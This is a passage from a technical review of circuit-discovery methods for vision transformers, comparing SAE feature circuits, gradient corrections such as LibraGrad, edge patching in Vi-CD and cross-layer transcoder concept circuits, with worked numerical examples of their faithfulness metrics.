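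In the last two blocks, which are closest to the decision, the SAE had the lower error. It had also done best there in 2024, when the group inserted concepts one by one and measured how well the prediction recovered. *Decompose the Model* nevertheless favoured k-means, partly because the SAE's concepts looked ambiguous. The 2026 paper adds that SAE dictionaries can be unstable, citing the work on archetypal SAEs. K-means also has a weakness in these blocks, where 2,048 channels give a dictionary of 16,384 concepts. Each concept gets an average of about three of the 50,000 vectors, so some may represent little more than individual pictures.

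The change of attribution rule matters because multiplying the scores together doesn't give the amount that a pixel contributed to a class through a concept. A sharing ratio is a fraction of a vector, while a link in the graph is an amount of alignment. CRP is less ambitious, but it uses one rule throughout, and its concept maps add up to the ordinary map for the class.

The term iERF has two meanings. In CAFE, it marks the pixels behind one feature, but in the ResNet50 graph it marks the pixels behind a whole vector, and each concept is labelled using the vectors closest to it. If a vector contains both "red" and "feathers", both concepts get the same pixels. For transformers, when Kim and colleagues need to combine AttnLRP's separate channel scores into a single score, they use the length of the vector of scores, which is the kind of free choice they criticise in LRP.

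The framework is better described as a common format with interchangeable parts than as one method, and the claims made for it are fairly modest. The 2024 graph paper referred to causal relationships between concepts, and CAFE originally stood for Causal Feature Explanation. The 2026 paper drops that name, disclaims "formal causal identification" and presents the framework as a way to generate plausible explanations, leaving interventions to future work.

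The common format is still useful because every node in the graph comes with pixels, both in the picture under study and in the ten closest examples from other pictures. Someone who doubts the label "sea-slug wrinkle" can check the pixels it is based on. A list of strongly activating images does not allow this check when the feature fires in the wrong place. The format also makes the diagnoses specific enough to test. For example, "The boxer concepts in the upper half outweighed the striped feline ones" identifies the concepts to remove, the region they came from and the label that should change.

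## Two kinds of circuit in vision transformers

The iERF group tested its concept graphs only on ResNet50, but two other groups have tested circuits in ViT-B, a common vision transformer with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, build circuits from SAE features. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, build them from attention heads and MLPs and use no concept dictionary. Both groups report faithful circuits, but they mean different things by "faithful" and use their circuits to answer different questions.

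### Features in place of the residual stream

Kim, Kim and colleagues train an SAE on the residual stream at each layer. They accept a dictionary only if its squared error is below 15% of the activation's squared length, so the part the dictionary misses can be up to 39% as long as the activation. They keep this part as an extra node in each layer, called the error term. The resulting graph, the residual replacement model, connects the features and error terms of each layer to those of the next.

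The graph leaves out attention heads and MLPs, so their effects appear only as changes in the next layer's features. This makes the graph much smaller, but an edge from "whiskers" to "cat face" does not show whether a head or an MLP made the connection.

The score of an edge from an earlier feature u to a later feature d is

I(u → d) = ∂m/∂d · ∂d/∂u · (u − u′)

Here u′ is the median of u over the dataset, and m is the target class's logit minus the average logit of all classes. This is attribution patching restricted to the effect that passes through d. Suppose "green" has an activation of 4 and a median of 0. If each unit of "green" raises "green fruit" by 0.5, and each unit of "green fruit" raises m by 2, the edge's score is 4 × 0.5 × 2 = 4.

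The search for a circuit works backwards from the last layer, where it keeps the k features that matter most to the class. In the layer before, it adds up each feature's edges to the features already kept, and keeps the k features with the highest totals. It repeats this step until it reaches the first layer.

Earlier methods for language models ranked each feature by its total effect through all later features. Suppose a water feature adds 3 to the "goose" logit, but only 0.5 of that passes through features already in the circuit. A feather feature adds 2, of which 1.5 passes through the circuit. The older rule ranks water first, but the new rule ranks feathers first because more of their effect passes through the circuit. Both rules add up signed scores, so features that mainly lower the logit rank last, and the circuit can miss them, as GCC's circuits do.

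The number of tokens is another difficulty. With 196 patch tokens and a class token, one feature can affect another through 197 × 197 = 38,809 pairs of tokens. Kim, Kim and colleagues average each feature over all tokens and keep a single edge between each pair of features. Because they need only the total, they can add up the later feature's effect over all tokens before computing gradients, instead of repeating the calculation for each token. This is about 200 times faster and takes a few seconds per image. The edge still includes effects that attention carried from one patch to another, but it doesn't show which patches were involved. They acknowledge that some of these interactions may matter, especially those with the class token.

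### Why transformer gradients need correcting

All these edge scores rely on gradients, which are less reliable in transformers than in convolutional networks. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) traces the problem to steps that multiply or divide one signal by another. In a ReLU network, gradient times input gives scores that add up to the output if the constant terms are scored too. Multiplying one signal by another breaks this equality. For f(x) = x · x at x = 3, the output is 9, but the gradient is 6, so gradient times input gives 18.

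Division can make gradient-times-input scores sum to zero, as if the input had contributed nothing. Transformers repeatedly apply layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The vector (5, 1) has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so it becomes (1, −1). Doubling the vector to (10, 2) gives the same result. Because scaling up the whole input does not change the output, the scores cancel out.

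LibraGrad changes the gradients but not the network's outputs. It treats the standard deviation as a constant. With the standard deviation fixed at 2, the first output in the example is (x₁ − x₂)/4, so the inputs score 1.25 and −0.25, which add up to the correct value of 1. The method also treats attention weights and the gating part of activation functions as constants. Mehri and colleagues prove that the scores then add up to the output.

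An attention head both selects which tokens to read and copies information from them. The correction treats the attention weights as constants, so the gradients measure only the copying. A feature that directs a head towards the cat's face, but supplies none of the information the head copies, gets no score for directing it. Circuits that use these gradients therefore omit how features influence which tokens a head reads, even though they include attention's effects on later features.

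Mehri and colleagues' deletion test on ViT-B gives higher scores to better attributions. The correction raised the score of FullGrad+, which adds up attributions from every layer, from 48.1 to 62.8, averaged over four datasets. Integrated gradients scored only 36.6, so averaging gradients along a path is no substitute for the correction. Plain gradient times input at the pixels improved only from 37.0 to 38.1. The large gains came mostly from methods that use hidden layers, which is encouraging for circuit analysis.

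Kim, Kim and colleagues extend the correction to SAE features. Their SAEs also divide activations by a standard deviation, which they treat as a constant too. But they leave out the scores of constant terms, so the scores in their graph may not add up exactly to the logit.

### What the correction does for circuits

Kim, Kim and colleagues test their circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images by setting everything outside a circuit to its median. Faithfulness is the share of the logit that the circuit recovers:

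(m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

| Faithfulness (%) | ViT-B | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Features ranked by total effect | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Features ranked by edges into the circuit | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| The same, with corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Random neurons | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Neurons ranked by edges into the circuit | 26.3 | 26.7 | 30.2 |
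| The same, with corrected gradients | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

On ViT-B, the new selection rule raised the feature circuits' scores by 9 points and the gradient correction raised them by 20. On CLIP, the selection rule added less than 2 points and the gradient correction added 30. The dictionaries were the same throughout, so the gradient correction, an attribution technique developed for heatmaps, produced much better circuits from the same concepts. A researcher could easily blame the dictionary for an unfaithful circuit when the gradients caused the problem.

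The 94.1% score is an average over circuits of many sizes, from none of the features to all of them. Random features can reach 30.2% because the average includes large random circuits, which contain many useful features. The circuits in the paper's diagrams, with three features per layer, may be much less faithful than the average.

The scoring is also lenient on circuits that overshoot the full model's logit, which can happen when a circuit leaves out features that lower the logit for the class. If the full model scores 10, the empty circuit 0 and the chosen circuit 15, the formula gives 150%, which Kim, Kim and colleagues reduce to 100%. The cap stops such circuits from raising the average above its proper range, but they still get a perfect score. Error terms can also raise a circuit's faithfulness score, because they count as nodes even though they carry signals that the dictionary failed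 to explain. Scores without the cap and without error terms would show how much each contributes.

The reverse test removes the circuit and keeps the rest. On ViT-B this reduced the logit by 99.6%, again averaged over circuit sizes. But removing random features reduced it by 78.1%, so the test does little to distinguish a good circuit from a poor one.

### Is the dictionary necessary?

With corrected gradients, feature circuits on ViT-B reached 94.1% and neuron circuits 61.4%. Kim, Kim and colleagues conclude that SAEs separate mixed neurons into distinct features, which allows smaller circuits. However, the neurons in this comparison appear to be single coordinates of the residual stream. These are an unpromising choice because heads and MLPs read and write combinations of coordinates, so training has little reason to give each coordinate its own meaning. It has more reason to do so for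 the hidden units inside an MLP, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

This choice made a large difference in a language model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits of hidden MLP units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the coordinates of the MLPs' outputs. With integrated gradients, the hidden-unit circuits still needed somewhat more nodes than SAE circuits. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP, an attribution method that also treats attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants, closed this gap, and about 200 neurons then gave almost perfect results.

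The result weakens the case that faithful circuits require a dictionary, although hidden units might do worse in a vision transformer, since recognising a goose is very different from handling subject–verb agreement in a language model. Running the test on ViT-B's hidden MLP units, with corrected gradients, would show how much of the 33-point gap comes from the choice of neurons. Neurons also have the advantage of leaving no error term. But even if they matched SAE features on faithfulness, people would still have to work out what each neuron means.

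### What the causality score measures

Faithfulness concerns only the final logit. To test the connections inside a circuit, Kim, Kim and colleagues remove the circuit's features in one layer and measure how much its features in later layers weaken. If removing "round shape" lowers "round fruit" from 10 to 4, the score for that pair is 60%. They average these scores over layers, features and circuit sizes and call the result causality. On ViT-B, causality was 35.6% for random features, 48.6% with plain gradients and 54.5% with corrected gradients.

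The metric is probably part of the reason it stays so low. Testing a small circuit removes only a few features, and the residual stream still carries everything else in that layer, including the error term, to later layers. A real link also lowers the score if it is suppressive, because removing the earlier feature makes the later one stronger.

The search also picks features for their effect on the logit. Kim, Kim and colleagues compared it with their own version of Cross-Layer Attribution, which instead picks units for their effect on later layers. That method reached a causality of 57.2%, but its faithfulness was only 56.3%, so a higher causality score doesn't mean a better explanation of the prediction. Still, the search's causality of 54.5% means that nearly half of a later feature's activation typically survives the removal. The arrows in a circuit diagram therefore show only some of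 what produces each feature.

### Reading 6,600 features

How much a feature circuit explains is limited by how well its nodes are described. Kim, Kim and colleagues annotated 200 features in each of 11 layers of the supervised ViT-B, DINOv2 and CLIP, about 6,600 in all. They found mostly colours, lines and other simple patterns in early layers and more objects and object parts in later ones.

They looked at individual patches as well as whole images, which matters in early layers, where a feature may respond to a single patch. One feature detects L-shaped corners only when they fit inside a patch. An annotator looking only at whole images would probably miss this.

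To compare features with neurons, the researchers rated 640 examples per layer without knowing whether each was a feature or a neuron. They scored an example 1 if it was interpretable, 0.5 if it might be and 0 if it was not. Sixteen students without expertise in the field did the same task for about two hours each. Both groups rated features as more interpretable than neurons in every layer. Scores were lower in the middle layers, where some features seemed to represent things like vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects.

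The ratings show that people could see a pattern in a feature's examples, but not that the pattern was the right one. A harder test would be to have people predict from a description which new images activate the feature. It is also uncertain how many of the 6,600 descriptions would carry over to SAEs trained with another random seed. *Inside the Visual Mind*, a 2026 paper, describes a way to read concepts and trace circuits automatically, which would make it easier to redo the annotation for a new dictionary.

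### From green to Granny Smith

In one example, Kim, Kim and colleagues trace how ViT-B recognises a Granny Smith apple, keeping three features per layer. Layers 0 to 5 mainly contain features for green. A round shape appears in layer 6, and by layer 8 the features respond to round fruits. In layer 9, a feature that is active only for Granny Smiths combines colour and shape, and it persists to the last layer. An attribution map could highlight the apple but could not show the order in which these features appear.

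The evidence for some steps is thin. Kim, Kim and colleagues suggest that two features in layer 3 combine to form one in layer 4, because their combined direction has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the layer 4 feature, compared with 0.44 and 0.48 separately. But another single feature in layer 3 has a higher similarity, 0.68. Removing the two features, separately and together, would be a more direct test.

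The curve circuit shows that the method can explain a feature as well as a class, since m can be the feature's activation. Kim, Kim and colleagues drew synthetic curves at many angles and found that curve detectors in the second layer each prefer a particular angle and together cover all angles. They then traced a more complex detector that responds to the upper half of a curve. Colour contrasts combine into a line detector, lines into a curve detector, and lines and curves into the final feature. Olah and colleagues had found similar stages in InceptionV1. The similarity makes the ViT-B circuit more believable, because the earlier work had examined the weights directly and the two networks are built very differently.

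A third circuit leads to a feature for the left side of an object. It combines several position detectors and includes the error term of layer 2, which people can't interpret.

The circuits can also expose misleading cues, such as graffiti that helps the model recognise freight cars. But each circuit explains only one image. Kim, Kim and colleagues warn that averaging circuits over a class may not be meaningful, because the model can reach the same answer in different ways for different images. Their circuits for images of the same class do become more alike in later layers, while circuits for different classes stay dissimilar.

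### Vi-CD: following the connections

Żukowska and colleagues' method, Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), keeps the heads and MLPs that the residual replacement model leaves out and treats each one as a node. An edge means that a later node takes as input what an earlier node added to the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can change what one node receives from another without changing the rest of its input. For example, the MLP in layer 8 can get an altered version of a head's output while the MLP in layer 9 still gets the original.

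To keep the number of edges manageable, all heads in a layer share one input node. A ViT-B then has about 2,000 edges. The heads still send their outputs separately, but the circuit can't give two heads in the same layer different inputs.

The method needs pairs of images that differ only in the object. Żukowska and colleagues take 128 images of a class that the model recognises, such as zebras, and use versions in which a segmentation model has found the zebra and an inpainting model has filled the gap with plausible background. The search then goes as follows:

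1. Run the model on the original and inpainted images and store what each part writes.
2. Take one edge and replace the original signal with the inpainted one.
3. If the zebra logit barely changes, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise, restore the original signal and keep the edge in the circuit.
4. Move on to the next edge, with all earlier replacements still in place.

At the end, only the circuit's edges carry signals from the original image. If the model still predicts "zebra", those edges are enough to carry the information missing from the inpainted version. Żukowska and colleagues set the cut-off in step 3 separately for each class, aiming for small circuits that keep over 80% of the model's performance.

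Because the replacements accumulate, the order in which the search tests edges matters when parts are redundant, as in the OR classifier from the first section. If two heads each send the next layer enough information about stripes, the search discards the edge it tests first and keeps the other, so the circuit doesn't show the redundancy.

### An advantage over uncorrected gradients

Żukowska and colleagues compare Vi-CD with two gradient-based methods. One is edge attribution patching (EAP), the fast method of Syed and colleagues. The other is EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients instead of a single gradient and comes from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024).

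On ViT-B, Vi-CD kept almost perfect accuracy on the target class with fewer than 10% of the edges, or at most about 200. Its circuits were about a tenth the size of equally accurate ones from EAP-IG. EAP did little better than removing edges at random. The pattern was similar on OpenCLIP.

A gradient method can fail by missing a single edge. In a language task, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's circuit performed poorly, although it overlapped more with a circuit found by patching than EAP-IG's circuit did. They think it lacked one crucial connection, from the input to the first MLP. Vi-CD would be less likely to discard such a connection, because it measures the effect of removing it.

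However, the comparison used ordinary gradients, without LibraGrad's correction. Kim, Kim and colleagues' neuron circuits were also hardly better than random on ViT-B with plain gradients (26.3% against 24.9%), and the correction raised them to 61.4%. It might improve EAP too. EAP-IG's path averaging doesn't rule this out, since integrated gradients did poorly in Mehri and colleagues' tests. The result shows that Vi-CD beats uncorrected gradient methods. Testing EAP with corrected gradients could show whether patching is worth the computation, which is considerable because Vi-CD must test every edge at least once.

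Another weakness of the accuracy test is that it uses only images of the target class, so a circuit that pushed the model towards "zebra" for any animal could pass. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits of two classes. They report that the merged circuit can distinguish those classes without further training, which suggests that the circuits carry information specific to each class. Running a zebra circuit on pictures of horses would test this more directly.

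### What overlapping circuits have in common

Żukowska and colleagues compare circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 200 edges each and share 150, their similarity is 150/250 = 0.6.

Related classes had more similar circuits. The Pembroke corgi circuit was more similar to the Cardigan corgi circuit than to those for revolvers or tench, a kind of fish. The revolver circuit was closest to those for rifles and assault rifles. This fits the idea that a network uses some of the same pathways for similar objects.

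But circuits for the same class also varied. When the researchers repeated the search with different samples of 128 images, the similarity between the resulting circuits was only 0.6 to 0.8. About 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class, forming a stable core. Edges from attention heads were the least stable, so an edge from a particular head to a particular MLP in one run may not appear in the next.

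Żukowska and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, meaning that the network has several partly overlapping ways to recognise the class. That is plausible, given how the search treats redundant components. But circuits also became more consistent as the number of images rose from 8 to 128, so some of the variation comes from using too few images. Repeating the search on the same images in a different order would help separate the two causes.

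Overlap is also a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same job, because the connections missing from one can matter more than those they share. For one language task, Hanna and colleagues found the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in a circuit identified by hand. It reproduced none of the behaviour. The corresponding circuit for another task reproduced 51%.

### Knowing the concept or knowing the route

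| | Residual replacement model | Vi-CD |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | SAE features and error terms | Attention heads and MLPs |
| Circuit covers | One image | 128 images of a class |
| How it finds edges | Corrected gradients | Patching one edge at a time |
| Neutral value | Median over the dataset | Value from the inpainted image |
| Faithfulness | Share of the logit recovered, averaged over circuit sizes | Accuracy on the target class at a given circuit size |

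For the Granny Smith, the residual replacement model shows that green and round features lead to an apple feature, but not which heads or MLPs combine them. Vi-CD could identify those heads and MLPs, but not whether a connection carries "green", "round" or both. Overlap between its circuits is therefore ambiguous, since an edge shared by two corgi circuits may carry fur texture for both breeds, or fur texture for one and ear shape for the other.

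Neither method shows where in the image the information was. The residual replacement model averages over tokens. Vi-CD keeps the tokens separate during the calculation but includes or excludes each edge for all of them together, so its edges connect parts of the network rather than patches of the image.

The circuits also cover different amounts of data. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* points out that links between SAE features usually hold for a particular input or batch, so it is hard to know whether they reflect consistent behaviour. Vi-CD searches over 128 images, so its circuits must work across varied images of zebras. A connection that matters for only a few of those images may affect the average too little to be kept.

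### Why 94.1% and "near-perfect" are not comparable

The difference in neutral values alone would make the two methods disagree. Suppose the classifier uses both the dog and the snow in a picture of a husky in snow. A snow feature is absent from most images, so its median is close to zero. Setting the feature to its median removes the snow and lowers the logit, so the residual replacement model can include the feature in the circuit.

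The inpainted picture still contains the snow. An edge that carries only information about snow has almost the same value in both versions, so Vi-CD can discard it without changing the logit. The model may still rely on the snow, and information about it still reaches the output through edges outside the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues intend this because they want circuits for the object itself. Their circuit explains why the model detects a husky instead of an empty snowy scene. The residual replacement model compares the husky picture with a set of typical activations, which may not correspond to any real image.

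Each choice also has side effects. Medians taken separately for thousands of features can form a combination that the network would never produce. Inpainting keeps the input closer to a real photograph, but if the inpainting model puts a rock where the husky was, the comparison is between a husky and a rock.

The two measures score the same output differently. Suppose the full model gives "zebra" a logit of 12 and "horse" 5, the empty circuit gives "zebra" 0, and the average logit is zero in every case. A circuit that gives "zebra" 6 and "horse" 5 recovers half of the zebra logit, so it is 50% faithful by Kim, Kim and colleagues' formula. It is right by Żukowska and colleagues' measure because it still puts zebra first. If the circuit instead gives "zebra" 11 and "horse" 12, it is 92% faithful but wrong, because it puts horse first.

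Experiments on language models show how large such differences can be. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. When they tested known circuits, the scores changed considerably depending on whether they ablated nodes or edges and on what they substituted for the original activations. They conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the test as well as the circuit, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task the circuit must perform.

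A fair comparison would test both circuits on the same ViT-B and image pairs, with the same measures of success. It could use the inpainted image's activations as the feature circuit's neutral values and score both circuits on the logit and on accuracy. Their sizes would still be hard to match, since 200 edges between heads and MLPs are not equivalent to 200 SAE features.

Researchers could also combine the two kinds of circuit, because both describe the same residual stream. Żukowska and colleagues suggest looking for the neurons that carry the most meaningful information within an edge, and SAE features could serve the same purpose. A researcher could take an edge from the zebra circuit, replace its signal with the one from the inpainted image, and record which features weaken in the layer that receives it. If "stripes" weakened and "grass" did not, the researcher could describe the edge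 by the information it carries as well as the components it connects. The same experiment on a horse circuit would show whether a shared edge carries the same information for both animals.

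## Circuits read from weights and circuits read from one image

The residual replacement model builds a new circuit for every image, while Vi-CD builds one for a whole class. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng try to get both a general circuit and a single-image circuit from the same learned dictionary. Their global concept circuit describes how concepts connect in a vision transformer regardless of the input, and their instance concept circuit shows the concepts and connections behind one prediction.

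### A dictionary that predicts what an MLP does

An SAE reconstructs its input activation, so it describes what a layer contains but not how the network computed it. An MLP usually sits between two SAE features, and its response to one feature depends on the rest of its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrate the problem with a language-model feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one sentence might show that this feature activates a later one, but not whether English surnames have the same effect or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without activating the later one.

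Dunefsky and colleagues propose replacing the MLP with a transcoder, a wide and sparse network that reads the MLP's input and predicts its output. Each concept in a transcoder has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream when it fires. Training the network to predict the MLP's output, rather than to reconstruct its own input as an SAE does, seems to do little harm to interpretability or accuracy. Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. In the image generator FLUX.1, *DifFRACT* (2026) found that transcoders reproduced MLP outputs as well as equally sparse SAEs, or slightly better.

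Chen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a variant that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied to language models. Its concepts write to the MLP output of their own layer and of every later layer:

z^l = φ(W_enc^l x^l)

ŷ^l = Σ_{k≤l} W_dec^{k→l} z^k

Here x^l is the input to the MLP in layer l, z^l is the sparse code, and ŷ^l is the predicted output. The function φ sets values below a learned threshold to zero. A concept in the first of 12 layers has 12 decoder vectors, one for each layer it can write to. This shortens circuits, because a concept that the network repeats in every layer can appear once instead of 12 times.

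Chen and colleagues trained CLTs on ImageNet activations from CLIP, DINO and a supervised ViT, including those of the class token. They chose 6,144 concepts per layer, with 35 of them active. Larger or less sparse dictionaries explained more of the variance, but their concepts were more likely to mix several meanings.

### One link from the weights, another from the image

Once training is over, the encoder and decoder vectors stay fixed, so they give a link between any two concepts without an image. Take an earlier concept s and a later concept t. The global link is

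w(s→t) = (Σ_l d_s^l) · e_t

where d_s^l is the decoder vector that s writes to layer l, e_t is the encoder vector of t, and the sum runs from the layer of s to the layer just before t. Suppose "yellow" is in layer 3 and "school bus" is in layer 5. "Yellow" writes (1, 0) in layer 3 and (2, 1) in layer 4, which add up to (3, 1). If the encoder vector of "school bus" is (2, −1), the link is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. Each unit of "yellow" then adds 5 to the input of "school bus" in the same token, apart from any rescaling by layer normalisation.

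For a single image, Chen and colleagues use attribution patching:

A(s→t) = a_s · ∂a_t/∂a_s

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the two concepts on that image. If "yellow" has an activation of 2, "school bus" is active and no other route connects them, the link is 2 × 5 = 10. If nothing in the picture is yellow, the link is 0, although the global link is still 5.

To make a readable diagram, they add up each link over all token positions, then discard concepts that contribute little to the logit, and then the weaker links. In their circuit for a picture of a school bus, CLIP's early layers contain concepts such as "blue" and "grid". These lead to "wheels" and "windows", and then to "working vehicle" and "school bus".

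Neither kind of link shows whether a concept needs both of two earlier concepts or only one of them. Suppose "wheels" and "windows" each have an activation of 1 and a link of 1 to "bus". If the threshold for "bus" is 1.5, it activates only when both are present, and if the threshold is 0.5, either is enough. The links are the same in both cases, just as integrated gradients gave the same attributions for models A and B. The CLT has learned a threshold for each concept, so a circuit diagram could show which case applies by including the thresholds.

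### Why a large weight can mean nothing

About 74,000 concepts (6,144 in each of 12 layers) share a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Their directions must overlap, so unrelated concepts can have large links by accident. If the two concepts never fire together, the link has no effect on what the network does. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference.

In the one-layer model that Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the size of a direct link between word fragments is a poor guide to its importance. The largest link from "IN" to a possible next fragment goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever the link affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Removing the 70% of links with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats, while removing the numerically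 smallest links raised the loss much more.

Chen and colleagues deal with interference by multiplying each global link by the proportion of the data in which both concepts fire. Suppose "seaweed" has a link of 5 to "vehicle" but the two fire together only 0.1% of the time, while "wheels" has a link of 0.5 and fires with "vehicle" 20% of the time:

- Seaweed: 5 × 0.001 = 0.005
- Wheels: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

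The seaweed link was ten times larger before weighting and is 20 times smaller afterwards.

The weighting also penalises real links between rare concepts. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a concept that fires only for zebras fires on about 0.1% of the images and can fire together with another concept on at most that many. A strong link from "stripes" to "zebra" could end up with the same 0.005 as the accidental one from "seaweed". This does little harm when ranking the inputs to "zebra", because its rarity limits all of them, but it is a bigger problem when comparing links across the whole network. Chen and colleagues add up the weighted links between each pair of layers and report that CLIP's strongest connections are between deep layers, DINO's are between shallow and middle layers, and the supervised ViT's are mostly between neighbouring layers. Some of this difference could come from how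 common the concepts in each layer are.

Counting how often concepts fire together also ignores how strongly they fire. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, separate three factors in the interactions between concepts in the same dictionary: the overlap between their directions, how often they fire together, and how strongly they fire when they do. Chen and colleagues' weighting leaves out the strength. Ameisen and colleagues include it in their version, which multiplies the link by the average of a_s, counting a_s as zero wherever t is inactive. If "seaweed" has an activation of 100 and "wheels" has an activation of 1 when each fires with "vehicle", the results are 0.5 and 0.1, so "seaweed" again ranks above "wheels".

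Leaving out activation strength also makes the links depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Two CLTs can be identical except that one has twice the activation for "yellow" and decoder vectors half as large. They make the same predictions for every image, but the global links from "yellow" are half as large in that one. Multiplying by average activation corrects this, but the frequency weighting doesn't, because "yellow" fires equally often in both.

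### Removing ten concepts

Chen and colleagues test the global circuit on 50 random ImageNet classes. For each class, they take the ten earlier concepts with the strongest global links, set each to its average activation and measure the classifier's accuracy. They repeat the test with concepts ranked by raw links, concepts ranked by co-firing alone, and random concepts.

| Accuracy | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
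|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random concepts removed | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by co-firing alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by raw links | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by weighted links | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The weighted links find the most important concepts in all three models. For CLIP, they lower accuracy by 0.38, more than raw links (0.12) and co-firing (0.10) combined. This makes sense if raw links and co-firing make different mistakes. Raw links can select concepts that are rarely present, while co-firing can select common concepts that are irrelevant to the class. A concept needs both a strong link and frequent co-firing to rank highly on the product of the two.

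The random concepts are a weak control, as random neurons were for GCC. Co-firing alone is a better comparison because it selects concepts that are often active with the target. Compared with co-firing, the result for CLIP is still large (0.50 against 0.22). The result for DINO is less certain because the difference between its weighted and raw links is only 0.05, smaller than the 0.06 by which removing random concepts from CLIP moved accuracy in the wrong direction.

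The test supports the choice of concepts more than the links between them, because removing "wheels" could lower accuracy on buses through paths that aren't in the graph. Kim and colleagues' removal test on ResNet50 checked the links more directly.

### How much the global circuit depends on data

Chen and colleagues call the global circuit input-invariant and say that they can recover it directly from the CLT's weights. This is true of the raw links, but they did much worse in the ablation test than the links that also include a statistic about a set of images. To draw the circuit for a class, Chen and colleagues run the model on images of that class, pick the concepts that fire most strongly in the last layer and trace back from them. The CLT also learned its concepts from ImageNet.

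The weighted circuit is better described as fixed for a given dataset. If someone ran the same CLIP model on pictures from a Finnish winter, "snow" and "car" would fire together more often and their link would grow, even though the model's weights had not changed. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about the weighting that Ameisen and colleagues use. Ameisen and colleagues observed that some extremely small raw links become strong after weighting, so the statistics do more than remove accidental links.

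Golimblevskaia and colleagues try to avoid this dependence in language models. They keep only links that are far larger than the rest, use them to predict which words should activate a concept, and then run the model on each word to check. They check because even very strong links do not always hold in other contexts. A researcher could try something similar with an image model, which has no vocabulary, by using plain pictures of single colours, textures and objects.

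A circuit that depends on the dataset can still be useful. Counting how often concepts fire together requires only forward passes, which take much less compute than calculating gradients between thousands of concepts over a whole dataset. Researchers could publish the circuit with the images used for the weighting, then repeat the count on a different set to see which links are stable.

### The comparison with SAE circuits

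Chen and colleagues also compare their instance circuits with circuits from SAEs with the same dictionary size and sparsity. They measure faithfulness much as Kim, Kim and colleagues did, but use averages instead of medians. Completeness is the same score for the model without the circuit, so lower is better. The CLT circuits did better on both measures, in all three models and at every circuit size. On CLIP, the average advantage was 24.4% for faithfulness and 22.1% for completeness. Using the circuits to guide changes to a model also raised accuracy for the hardest group in the Waterbirds dataset from 48% to 71%.

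In the faithfulness test, however, Chen and colleagues combined the instance circuits of all the images in a class and tested only the combined circuit. A combined circuit can do well even if many of the single-image circuits leave out something important, so the scores are of little help in judging how far a user can trust the circuit diagram for one image.

The CLT also has two advantages in this comparison besides its concepts. First, a 12-layer CLT has 78 decoder matrices, because each layer writes to itself and to all later ones, while 12 SAEs have only 12. Second, the CLT replaces the MLPs with sums, whereas links between SAE features have to pass through the MLPs, where gradients can be misleading. The gradient correction that Kim, Kim and colleagues applied to SAE circuits could narrow the gap.

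### Do the two circuits agree?

Both circuits use the same dictionary, so they are easy to compare, but Chen and colleagues do not report how much they overlap. The two circuits can differ without either being wrong. A strong global link from "yellow" to "school bus" has no effect on a black-and-white photograph. In a picture of a dog in a knitted jumper, "wool" might contribute to "dog", but the global circuit may leave that link out because the two concepts rarely fire together.

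One could measure the overlap by checking how many of each image's strongest links appear in the circuit for its class. Low overlap would not show that either circuit was wrong, because unusual images should have unusual circuits. Comparing the overlap for correctly classified and misclassified images would be more informative. If the misclassified images had far more of their strongest links outside the class circuit, that circuit would be a useful standard for spotting odd decisions.

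Weighting the global links by activation, as Ameisen and colleagues do, would make the two circuits exactly related for the direct route within one token. On one image, the direct link from s to t is a_s · w(s→t) when t is active and zero otherwise, and the average of these links over a dataset is the activation-weighted global link. Any remaining disagreement between the global circuit and the average of the instance circuits would then come from routes through attention or other concepts. Chen and colleagues weight by frequency alone, so their global circuit is not an average of their instance circuits, and a mismatch would be harder to interpret.

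### Attention stays as it is

A CLT replaces only the MLPs, so the global links leave out the information that attention moves between tokens. This is a serious gap in a vision transformer, because the classifier often uses only the class token. If "wheels" fires on a patch, attention has to carry that information to the class token before it can affect the prediction. The global link covers only concepts in the same token. If the co-firing count covers whole images, it can even strengthen a link between concepts in different tokens, which the direct route cannot connect.

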